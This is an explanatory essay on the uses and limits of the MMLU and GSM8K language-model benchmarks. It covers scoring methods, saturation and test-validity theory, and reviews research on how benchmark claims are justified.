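# Using MMLU, GSM8K and other popular benchmarks beyond their intended purpose

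## What MMLU and GSM8K test, and what their authors built them for

In research on language models, a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress. Two of the most familiar are MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), a collection of arithmetic word problems. A score on either is the percentage of items the model got right.

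People often treat a high MMLU score as a sign of general intelligence and a high GSM8K score as a sign that the model can reason. They sometimes also cite both scores in arguments about whether a model is ready for professional work or safe to release. How well the scores support these conclusions depends on what the two tests contain and on their intended use, meaning the purpose and the kind of conclusion their authors say they built them for.

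### How a model takes the tests

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Testers have to turn those probabilities into exam answers, and they can do this in more than one way.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU and tested models on it with few-shot prompts. Each prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the new question with its four options, and the word "Answer:". The researchers take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability at that point as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Random guessing scores 25% on average. A zero-shot prompt omits the solved examples.

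Many companies sell access to their models without exposing these probabilities, so testers now often have the model write out a letter. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tested 25 models this way, giving every model the same five examples per subject. Their scores were often close to the developers' own, but Claude 2.1 got 73.5% where its developer had reported 78.5%. They also criticised a Google blog post for comparing Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 using scores from different prompting methods. Gemini Ultra's 90.04% came from a method in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers, while GPT-4's 86.4% came from an ordinary five-example prompt. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

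Newer models have the same problem. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on a family of small models, lists one open model's MMLU scores as 74.6% in the default format, 76.7% with five examples and 48.0% in a "cloze" format, which usually hides the lettered options and compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. Another model in the same comparison falls from 77.4% to 71.9% with the five examples.

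In GSM8K, the model writes out a solution instead of choosing from a list of options, and a program checks only whether the final number exactly matches the answer key. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, acknowledges that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. The steps still affect the score, even though they aren't graded. When the researchers trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to give the answer straight away, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

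### MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects

MMLU contains 15,908 questions, which graduate and undergraduate students collected by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. One high school mathematics item gives the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the number of entries. The right answer is 76 because both ends count, and 75 is meant to catch anyone who only subtracts 25 from 100. In a much longer law item, a salesman ignores a no-trespassing sign, an explosive charge buried in the driveway injures him, and the test-taker has to pick the correct statement about whether he can recover damages.

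Hendrycks and colleagues chose a multiple-choice format for MMLU because it is simple to mark. They considered testing free-form writing, but noted that it is notoriously hard to evaluate and lacks a standard metric.

The headline score is an average over all the questions, so a subject counts in proportion to its length. If subject *s* has *n*ₛ test questions and the model's accuracy on it is *a*ₛ, the score is Σ*n*ₛ*a*ₛ / Σ*n*ₛ. The lengths differ a great deal. EvalScope's *MMLU* page, part of the documentation for an open-source testing tool, lists 14,042 test questions (the original paper gives 14,079), divided like this at the two extremes:

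| Subject | Test questions | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 10.9% |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 6.4% |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 5.6% |
| Professional psychology | 612 | 4.4% |
| High school psychology | 545 | 3.9% |
| College mathematics | 100 | 0.7% |
| Computer security | 100 | 0.7% |

The five largest subjects supply 31% of the questions, and the two psychology subjects together have more questions than all five subjects in mathematics and statistics. A 20-point improvement in professional law raises a model's overall score by 2.2 points, while the same improvement in college mathematics raises it by 0.14. These weights follow from how many practice questions the students could find and use, and nobody seems to have chosen them to reflect what matters in general knowledge. Building a dataset this way is reasonable, but it gives little reason to treat the average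 as a balanced measure of knowledge.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored 34.5% on MMLU. They had no special training in subjects like torts and econometrics, so a score not far above chance is about what one would expect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated "expert-level" accuracy at 89.8% without giving experts the test. They used the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile on the real exams behind the questions where they could find it, and "an educated guess" where they could not. For the medical licensing exam, for example, the 95th-percentile accuracy was around 87%.

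So 89.8% is the score of an imaginary panel with a very strong candidate for each subject, and some of the panel's marks are estimates. No individual scores like that across 57 subjects. The number works as a rough indication of how much models could still improve in 2020, but much less well as a threshold for saying that a model has overtaken human experts, especially when the margin is a fraction of a point.

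"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" also checks for contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. A model that has memorised a question should find its wording unusually probable and should also tend to answer it correctly. GPT-3 showed the opposite pattern across subjects, with a correlation between the probability of the questions and accuracy of −0.43 without examples and −0.56 with them. This is some evidence that GPT-3 had not memorised the questions, though averages over whole subjects could easily hide scattered memorised questions. The result doesn't apply to later models, which developers trained after the questions and answers had gone online.

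### GSM8K: arithmetic in several steps

OpenAI created GSM8K, a set of roughly 8,500 original problems. Freelance contractors wrote the first thousand, and workers at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the rest. The writers could start from seed questions generated by GPT-3. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded those with conflicting answers. A further check on a subset still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems. The authors used this figure to estimate the share with serious errors or ambiguities, but said subtler errors might be more common.

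Every GSM8K problem takes between two and eight steps and needs only basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. The written solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies 8 by 12 to get 96 cookies, and divides 96 by 16 to get 6 cookies each. The problem is still a test because a mistake at any step, such as forgetting to convert dozens into cookies, makes the final answer wrong.

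According to Cobbe and colleagues, a bright middle school student should be able to solve every GSM8K problem. OpenAI's announcement of the dataset gives little human evidence for this. A small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test made from the dataset, while the company's best system scored 55% on the same problems.

The team built GSM8K to test whether a model could improve by checking its own work, and the dataset's split reflects that purpose, with about 7,500 problems for training and only about 1,000 for testing. They first trained one model, the generator, on the problems, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final number. They then used those labels to train a verifier, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the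 verifier picked one. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model without one.

MMLU and GSM8K differ more than their frequent pairing in tables suggests. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", which introduced MMLU, deliberately provides no large training set, because the benchmark was meant to test what a model had learned from general reading. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", which introduced GSM8K, trains models on thousands of similar problems before testing them and gives them a calculator. Reports today usually score both benchmarks with few-shot prompts, so even a routine GSM8K score uses a different procedure from the paper's.

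### Stated purposes and larger phrases

Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU "to measure knowledge acquired during pretraining", the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text from the internet and books. They also wanted it to expose blind spots, and much of their paper is about uneven performance across subjects. GPT-3's average of 43.9% hides a range from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, as well as a higher score on college mathematics (35.0%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%).

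Cobbe and colleagues likewise say they made GSM8K to diagnose the failures of then-current models and support research. They chose problems hard enough to leave the models of 2021 room for improvement, but easy enough that some methods would work.

Both groups also make broader claims for their benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MMLU as covering "the breadth and depth of a model's academic and professional understanding". They argue that it is "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost" because a model must be well-rounded and develop expert-level problem-solving ability to succeed at it. Cobbe and colleagues call the GSM8K problems "useful for probing the informal reasoning ability of large language models". In its announcement, OpenAI calls grade school maths "an ideal testbed" for capabilities needed in "more general AI".

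The original papers are partly ambiguous about intended use, so a reader who treats MMLU as an index of general understanding has some basis for doing so. But the papers give more support to their narrow purposes, which the choice of questions, the prompts and the analysis all serve. Their broader statements are predictions about what a high score would require, made when no model had one. The MMLU paper doesn't test whether only a well-rounded expert problem-solver could reach 90%, though that was reasonable to think in 2020.

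### Three ways of going beyond the intended use

People most often stretch these benchmarks by treating a score as a measure of a whole ability, using grade school word problems to judge mathematical reasoning or exam questions to judge general knowledge. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says on its *MMLU* page that model reports frequently use the benchmark as a headline indicator of general knowledge. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) goes further, listing MMLU and GSM8K scores for three models to characterise their "instruction-following and reasoning strength". One model leads on both tests, with 79.7% and 90.2%, and the paper concludes that it is the strongest of the three in both respects. Neither test measures how well a model follows instructions, beyond whether it produces an answer in the expected form, although the scores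 are a quick and sensible way to choose among three research models, and the gaps are large.

People also use benchmark scores to judge how useful a model would be in a job, not just its ability. One of MMLU's professional medicine questions describes a man after a thyroid operation, gives his blood test results, and offers four blood vessels that the surgeon might have damaged. Somebody has already examined the patient, ordered the right tests and guaranteed that the correct explanation is on the list. A working doctor, or a worried patient typing into a chatbot, has none of that done in advance. Even if a high score on these questions shows medical knowledge, the model may be of little help because the person using it leaves out an important symptom or misreads the reply.

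The MMLU paper itself gives some basis for extending its scores from ability to safety. GPT-3 did badly on professional law and on moral scenarios, a set of questions about whether ordinary people would judge a described action to be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues found this worrying and wrote that high performance on such tasks is "crucial" if future systems are to be aligned with human values. That makes moral knowledge necessary for safety but not sufficient, since a model can correctly predict that people would condemn an action and still take it. More knowledge can even make a model less safe. MMLU's computer security questions cover malware, for example, and knowledge of malware can help attackers as well as defenders.

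Each of these extensions needs different evidence, and a single claim can depend on several of them. Someone who cites an MMLU score as a reason to trust a model in a hospital is relying on all of them. Even the step from a score to an ability depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the property it is supposed to measure.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model trained in the ordinary way would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. They extended their results in a straight line to get this figure, a method they described as naive. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, gives 90.8% for a base model with 284 billion parameters, about 35,000 times fewer. A base model has been through pretraining but not the later training that turns it into an assistant. *No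 Second Run* (2026) reports 92.8% for a base model roughly a tenth the size of DeepSeek's.

Models have also reached the goal that MMLU's authors set. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts the leading models at or above the human baseline. Attention has moved to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per question, but by early 2026 the top 15 models all scored above 87% on it.

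A benchmark is usually called saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. The *DeepSeek-V4* report illustrates this with results for three of DeepSeek's base models, run on many tests under the same settings.

| Test | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| GSM8K | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |

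SimpleQA Verified consists of short factual questions with no answer options. DeepSeek lists it under world knowledge, alongside MMLU. Between the oldest model and the strongest, the MMLU score rose by 2.3 points and the SimpleQA Verified score by 26.9, so someone who looked only at MMLU would have missed most of the change.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation, since a new kind of model might still pull ahead. Its index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty.

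Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index depends on how they estimate uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so MMLU's 14,042 questions count as about 118. If the best and fifth-best models scored 92% and 90%, the index would be 0.75, which they class as high saturation. With the full number of questions, it would be practically zero, because a two-point gap on 14,042 questions is very unlikely to be chance. They found that this choice barely changes the ranking of benchmarks by saturation but moves most of them into a different category. They add that saturation is not always bad, since saturation of a valid test means that models can now do the task.

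MMLU and GSM8K are mostly no longer useful for comparing frontier models. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlights a 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model finds its way in unfamiliar environments. Scores still vary widely among smaller models. *Think Twice* reports GSM8K scores from under 25% to over 85% for open base models.

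## When a score supports a claim: the theory of test validity

Validity theory is about when it is reasonable to draw broader conclusions from a test score. For example, a school that gives its pupils an intelligence test sees only their answers, but it wants to know how they will cope with lessons they haven't had. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, and most of the theory concerns tests for people, but researchers have begun to apply it to benchmarks.

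### From valid tests to valid interpretations

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes four ways to validate a test. For predictive validity, researchers check whether scores correlate with an outcome measured later. For concurrent validity, they measure both at about the same time, for example to see whether a multiple-choice spelling test could replace dictation. For content validity, they define a universe of possible items and show that the test samples it systematically. They use construct validity when no outcome or universe of items fully defines the quality they want to measure, such as anxiety or intelligence.

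In one of their examples, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That number is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. It helps that the test also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Psychologists call agreement with other measures of the same construct convergent validity, and weak agreement with measures of different constructs discriminant validity.

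A construct gets its meaning from what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They illustrate this with temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and a column of mercury was a plausible measure partly because it roughly agreed with touch. Its readings also fitted melting points and gas pressure much more neatly than touch did, and physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that explained why. People now trust a thermometer even when the room feels warmer than the reading. A test can end up better than the standard first used to check it, provided that enough other evidence supports it.

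Cronbach and Meehl also wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is, instead of declaring it valid or not. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variation the two tests share, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that partly captures creativity, a tentative lower bound for creativity's share is 36%, which puts that share between 36% and 84%. Researchers can also ask how much of the variation in GSM8K scores reflects reasoning, since differences between models could also come from reading comprehension or from practice on very similar problems.

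Cronbach and Meehl report the view that a test still has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching for it also improves pupils' work in school, but has little if coaching raises only the test scores. So when a developer has trained a model on thousands of grade school problems, we also need to know whether the training helped with anything else.

The psychologist Samuel Messick later treated every kind of validity as part of construct validity, and argued that the consequences of using a test matter too. Michael Kane then shifted the focus from the test to the argument people make with it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) explains that, for Kane, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted or used. The person making a claim first states the intended conclusion and the conditions under which it would follow, then gathers evidence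 for and against those conditions, and narrows the conclusion if some of them fail. On this view, we can judge the validity of MMLU only with respect to a specific conclusion someone wants to draw from its scores.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues instead hold that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores, regardless of how the scores are used. Freiesleben and Zezulka think this view is compatible with Kane's, since Borsboom describes what validity is and Kane describes how to establish it. That seems right, but Borsboom's definition raises the question of whether "reasoning" in a language model is a single thing that could cause differences in scores, and this question is easy to skip when following Kane's procedure.

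### The steps from a score to a decision

Suppose a model gets 90% on 1,000 GSM8K problems, and a company wants to use it in an app that explains arithmetic homework to children. Justifying the launch from that score takes four steps.

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| From these answers to similar questions | A correct answer key, enough items, a defined set from which they come, and no training on them |
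| From similar questions to mathematical reasoning | Agreement with other tests of reasoning, less agreement with tests of memory or reading, and a theory of what reasoning includes |
| From reasoning to helping with homework | Trials with real homework and real children |
| From helping with homework to launching the app | The cost of mistakes, the alternatives, and the effects on different groups of children |

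Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison of an argument to a bridge with several spans. If one step fails, that can be enough to undermine the conclusion. Small doubts about each step also add up, so someone who is 90% sure of each of the four steps, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 66% sure that all four hold.

Statistics helps most with the first step. If *a* is the accuracy on *n* independent items, the standard error is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), which is 0.95 points for 90% on 1,000 items. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, or about ±1.9 points here. This interval accounts only for chance in which items were on the test. It leaves out contamination, answer-key errors and the choice of prompt, which can matter far more, as one model's much lower MMLU score in the cloze format showed. It also doesn't apply to questions of a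 different kind.

Models' scores can fall even when new questions are similar to the old ones. Researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph, by following the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse, although the test was large enough to keep sampling error small. The researchers blamed subtle differences in how they had collected the images. But the models' *ranking* stayed the same, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better more firmly than claims about how good any of them is. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), however, say in *Position* that such rankings are stable only when the models have the same training data, which is rarely true of language models from different companies.

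Correlations between benchmarks, the obvious evidence for the second step, can mislead. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. But the scores may correlate because all these tests mostly reflect how much computing power went into training. A researcher who wants to show that GSM8K measures reasoning therefore needs discriminant evidence, which comes from cases where the two explanations predict different scores, such as two models of similar size and training that differ in how well they reason on other tasks.

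People can sometimes use a test score without making any claim about an ability. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks might still use a block test because it predicts something the employer does care about. In the same way, the homework company could try twenty models with children and check whether those with higher GSM8K scores give better explanations. If they do, the company can use the score to shortlist the next model without deciding what mathematical reasoning is. But this works only for tasks that somebody has already tried. Claims about general abilities are attractive because they would also cover new tasks, but that broader coverage means they need more evidence.

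The last step, making a decision based on the score, depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong explanation is a nuisance if a teacher will check it, but a child working alone may learn it. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that interpreting a score correctly doesn't by itself justify a decision, and that a bad decision doesn't show that the interpretation was wrong.

### How the mix of questions changes the result

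Even if a model answers each type of question equally well on a test and at work, its overall accuracy can differ, because the two may contain different proportions of each type. Let *a*ₖ be the model's accuracy on type *k*, *p*ₖ that type's share of the test and *q*ₖ its share of the questions people really ask. Then

score = Σ*p*ₖ*a*ₖ  and  performance in use = Σ*q*ₖ*a*ₖ.

Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of recall questions and 60% of calculation questions. On a test with 80% recall and 20% calculation questions, it scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%. If 80% of users' questions need a calculation and the rest need recall, the same model gets 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67% right.

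The gap equals Σ(*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ)*a*ₖ. With two types, that is the shift in the mix times the difference in accuracy, here 0.6 × 35 = 21 points. A model that is equally accurate on every type scores the same under any mix, so a broad reading of the score is safer when accuracy varies less between types. A change of mix can also reverse the ranking of two models. A second model with 85% on recall and 80% on calculation scores 84% on the test, four points behind the first model, but 81% in use, fourteen points ahead.

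MMLU has many more questions in some subjects than in others. Sühr and colleagues count 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry, so if a model gained 10 percentage points in law and lost 50 in chemistry, its overall score would still rise slightly.

Leaving a type of request off a test entirely is worse than including too few examples of it, because the model could fail every request of that type without lowering its score. Suppose 30% of users' requests lack information that the model should ask for, and the test contains no such requests. If the other 70% match the test and the model gets 88% of them right, its accuracy in use could be anywhere from 62% to 92%.

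Benchmark publishers can partly fix this by reporting accuracy for each type, so that readers can apply their own *q*ₖ. But accuracy estimates are noisier for smaller groups of items. For one of MMLU's 100-question subjects, the interval around a score of 90% is nearly ±6 points. Reweighting also can't correct for a change in the task itself, such as when users ask questions without the four answer options that the test provides.

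### What a GPQA score supports

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, turn these ideas into a procedure that starts from the claim. The first step is to decide whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly (such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook), or a construct (such as mathematical reasoning). If the claim is about what the benchmark itself measures, the main concerns are whether the items cover the subject (content validity) and whether the result holds in other settings (external validity). A claim about a different criterion also needs evidence that performance on the benchmark predicts that criterion. A claim about a construct needs the most evidence, including convergent and discriminant evidence. The consequences of acting on the claim matter in every case.

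Their main example is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only about 65% of them correctly. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief about the same framework, compare three claims that someone might base on a high GPQA score:

- The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. They find this mostly supported.
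- It can accurately answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence, such as questions from medicine and engineering and questions without answer options.
- It has general reasoning ability. They find this largely unsupported, because GPQA's authors didn't compare its scores with other tests of reasoning or show that it separates reasoning from knowledge and memory.

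Salaudeen and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective, and for simplicity they considered only the evidence in the original GPQA paper. "Unsupported" here therefore means that the evidence isn't in that paper, though later studies might supply it. They say themselves that validation should draw on many studies. They also don't seem to have a settled view of the narrowest claim. The longer paper calls GPQA's generalisation to other science tests "unverified", while the brief credits it with "demonstrating generalization" to other graduate-level assessments. If the people who devised the procedure can reach different answers about the same benchmark, others will too, so the procedure is more useful for finding disagreements than for resolving them.

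The validity framework has one clear advantage over simply rejecting flawed benchmarks, which is that it lets an imperfect test support a narrower claim. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk about the framework, mentions that GPQA was built to study scalable oversight, or how to supervise AI systems on questions that the supervisors can't easily answer themselves. One person might use a GPQA score to decide whether a model can write a research paper, and another to decide whether it can help with high school homework. Neither is the intended use, but the second claim is much easier to support. Whether a benchmark can be used beyond its purpose depends on how far the new claim is from what the items measure, and how much evidence connects the two.

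### Exams written for people

MMLU's use of questions from human exams raises a separate problem. Sühr and colleagues compare giving such tests to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. In their view, test makers calibrate a psychological or educational test on a particular group of people, so its scores need not mean the same thing for anything outside that group.

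The technical version of this is measurement invariance. Let *X* be the answers, *ξ* the trait and *g* a group. A test has measurement invariance if the distribution of *X* given *ξ* doesn't depend on *g*, so that two test-takers with the same amount of the trait have the same chances of each answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers often check this with a simple model of each item, *X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ, in which the loading *λ*ᵢ shows how strongly the answer depends on the trait and *ε*ᵢ is noise. If an item's loading differs clearly between groups, the item doesn't work the same way in both.

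Sühr and colleagues test this with a personality questionnaire. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, should reflect open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people but 0.25 over 100 runs of GPT-4, a 2023 model, so open-mindedness explains about 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. They also cite Jung and colleagues (2026), who found that tests of sexism, racism and morality don't transfer to language models either.

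This is good evidence against giving chatbots personality profiles, but weaker evidence about exams. The worked example uses one item and one old model, and it treats repeated runs of that model as if they were a population. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the questionnaire's items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. More importantly, a personality item has no right answer, so its meaning depends entirely on how people with different personalities respond. An arithmetic problem has the same right answer for everybody, so a score of 90% shows that a model solved 90% of the problems, however much it differs from a schoolchild.

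The argument is stronger against the further conclusions people draw from an exam result. Examiners can leave a lot out because they know who is taking the exam. Someone who passes a bar exam has almost certainly learnt that lawyers mustn't invent court cases, so there is little point in testing it. Nobody can assume that of a model with the same mark. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI, though they don't show that those lawyers had relied on an exam score. So MMLU's medical questions can still show that a model knows the answers to medical questions, but anything else that a pass mark implies about a human doctor needs separate evidence in a model's case.

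### Can a finite test support a general claim?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make the most sweeping objection to broad readings in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. Its rooms are an arbitrary jumble, including one just for carrots, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks of "general" ability are like this museum. Any dataset is finite, and somebody made it in a particular place for particular reasons, so even a larger one can't represent an open-ended ability such as understanding language.

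Raji and colleagues examine ImageNet and GLUE, a 2018 collection of English language tasks. GLUE's makers asked colleagues informally for suggestions, received 30, and discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. The eight or nine tasks that remained all involved classifying sentences or pairs of sentences. In ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and 1% from China. Raji and colleagues also describe how such benchmarks end up in marketing. In 2021 Microsoft called one model's result on GLUE's successor a milestone "toward general AI".

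Raji and colleagues' paper combines two arguments, and one of them, that benchmarks are finite, would disqualify every test if it were enough on its own, including driving tests and opinion polls. A poll of 1,000 people can support a claim about millions because the pollster knows who the millions are and has a defensible way of choosing the 1,000. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl similarly refused to dismiss inferences from a pattern of correlations as "pure speculation". The alternatives that Raji and colleagues recommend, such as audits and systematic test suites, are also finite.

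Their argument about selection is much stronger. They accept that a legitimate general test would contain tasks chosen "systematically, or with reference to specific theories" of the ability, and complain that existing benchmarks are samples of convenience. By that standard, GSM8K supports a narrow claim fairly well. The GSM8K paper describes a recognisable set of problems, and anyone who doubts a score can write new problems of the same kind and see whether the model solves them. MMLU is weaker because no list of all academic and professional knowledge exists to sample from, and the students who built it used the practice questions they could find online.

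Without a full list of the problems a claim covers, a theory can justify the choice of test items. Suppose a theory said that solving arithmetic word problems involves picking out the relevant quantities, choosing the operations and keeping track of intermediate results. A test with items for each part, alone and in combination, could support a claim about problems that nobody has written yet, as long as the theory had also made correct predictions elsewhere. Freiesleben and Zezulka set two similar conditions for claims about a model's capabilities: a plausible theory of the construct and how it relates to others, and items that represent what the theory connects to it. They think such tests are worth pursuing because people use language models for far too many tasks to test each one, but they admit that nobody knows how far theories of human thinking apply to these models.

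Breadth may partly substitute for theory. If models that do well in one subject nearly always do well in the others, almost any varied set of questions, even one collected haphazardly, would rank them in much the same order. Researchers can check whether models are this consistent across subjects by comparing many of them. Breadth would give less support to claims about a particular level of ability, or about tasks unlike any in the set.

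It would also be unfair to hold benchmarks to a standard that human tests usually don't meet in practice. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with nomological networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Benchmark researchers have an advantage because they can retrain a model, change one detail of a question, or run the same test a thousand times without fatigue or memory of earlier attempts affecting the results.

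## What benchmark papers and model announcements claim

Whether a benchmark is valid depends on what people conclude from it. Researchers have studied these conclusions in papers that introduce benchmarks and in companies' announcements of new models.

### How researchers describe their own benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, kept the 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract, and used GPT-4o mini to discard those that looked irrelevant, which left 522. In a check on 50 papers, GPT-4o mini kept eight of the nine that people judged relevant. A team of 29 experts then excluded 77 of the 522 and answered a long list of questions about each of the rest.

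Usually only one expert answered the questions about each paper. To check how much the answers depended on the reader, a second expert independently answered them for a random sample of 46 papers. Bean and colleagues report the share of papers on which the two agreed, *P*, and a chance-corrected version, *κ* = (*P* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*), where *k* is the number of possible answers. Perfect agreement gives a *κ* of 1, and picking answers at random gives about 0.

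| Question | Result | Agreement | *κ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the authors define what they measure? | 78.2% do | 54% | 0.07 |
| Is the definition contested? | 47.8% of definitions are | 49% | 0.32 |
| Do the authors give evidence of validity? | 53.4% do | 54% | 0.31 |
| Do they compare models with people? | 32.4% do | 80% | 0.61 |
| Do they use statistical tests or uncertainty estimates? | 16.0% do | not given | not given |
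| Do their claims fit their own definition? | 96% do | 93% | 0.85 |

The experts agreed on definitions less often than two people who each answered "yes" at random 78% of the time, who would agree on about 66% of papers (0.78² + 0.22²). The 78.2% figure therefore depends heavily on what a particular reader counts as a definition, and the 53.4% for evidence of validity is not much more reliable. The figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable, even without a *κ*, because it is easier to see whether a paper has error bars than whether it has defined "reasoning". If two specialists can't agree on whether a benchmark paper defines its construct, someone who sees only the score has little chance of working out what the benchmark measures.

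The experts agreed that benchmark authors rarely make claims that go beyond their own definitions of what the benchmark measures. They found 435 cases where the claims fitted the definition and 18 where they didn't. This counts against the idea that researchers routinely exaggerate what their benchmarks show, though a broad enough definition would allow very broad claims to count as fitting.

Evidence about practical use is much rarer. Bean and colleagues say that 31.2% of the papers compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting, but their appendix shows that in 119 cases the expert simply judged the benchmark itself to be realistic. The authors compared its results with results from a more realistic setting, such as doctors using the model at work, in only 23 cases. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many authors, including MMLU's, also chose their items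 for convenience, with 12.3% relying entirely on easily available datasets and another 27.0% relying on them in part.

### An audit of GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of eight recommendations and applied it to GSM8K, which did fairly well. The GSM8K paper describes both the task and the informal reasoning it was meant to probe, and it reports results over several runs. The problems were newly written, and other workers checked the answers.

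Most of the criticisms are about things GSM8K lacks. It has no secret set of extra problems and no canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it. The GSM8K paper doesn't analyse the kinds of mistakes models made or test reworded versions of the same problem. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably helped raise scores over the years.

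They also recommend separating the abilities that a GSM8K problem combines. The original team gave its models a calculator, but other testers may not, so scores can differ even when models reason equally well. One remedy is to let the model answer with an expression and have the scoring program evaluate it. For the problem about Beth's cookies, the model could write 4 × 2 × 12 / 16, and the program would calculate 6. Another suggestion is to rate how much reading comprehension and how much logic each problem requires. If models failed mainly on problems with complicated wording, a low score would reflect their reading more than their reasoning.

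Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is "generally valid" for measuring performance on grade school maths questions, and that the GSM8K paper should have been clearer about how this relates to logical reasoning in general. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle much, because answering grade school maths questions is almost exactly what the test involves. Elsewhere in their paper, they describe GSM8K's target as "multi-step mathematical reasoning", but they never quite say whether it is valid for measuring that. Most of the disagreement about GSM8K is over whether solving its problems demonstrates this broader ability.

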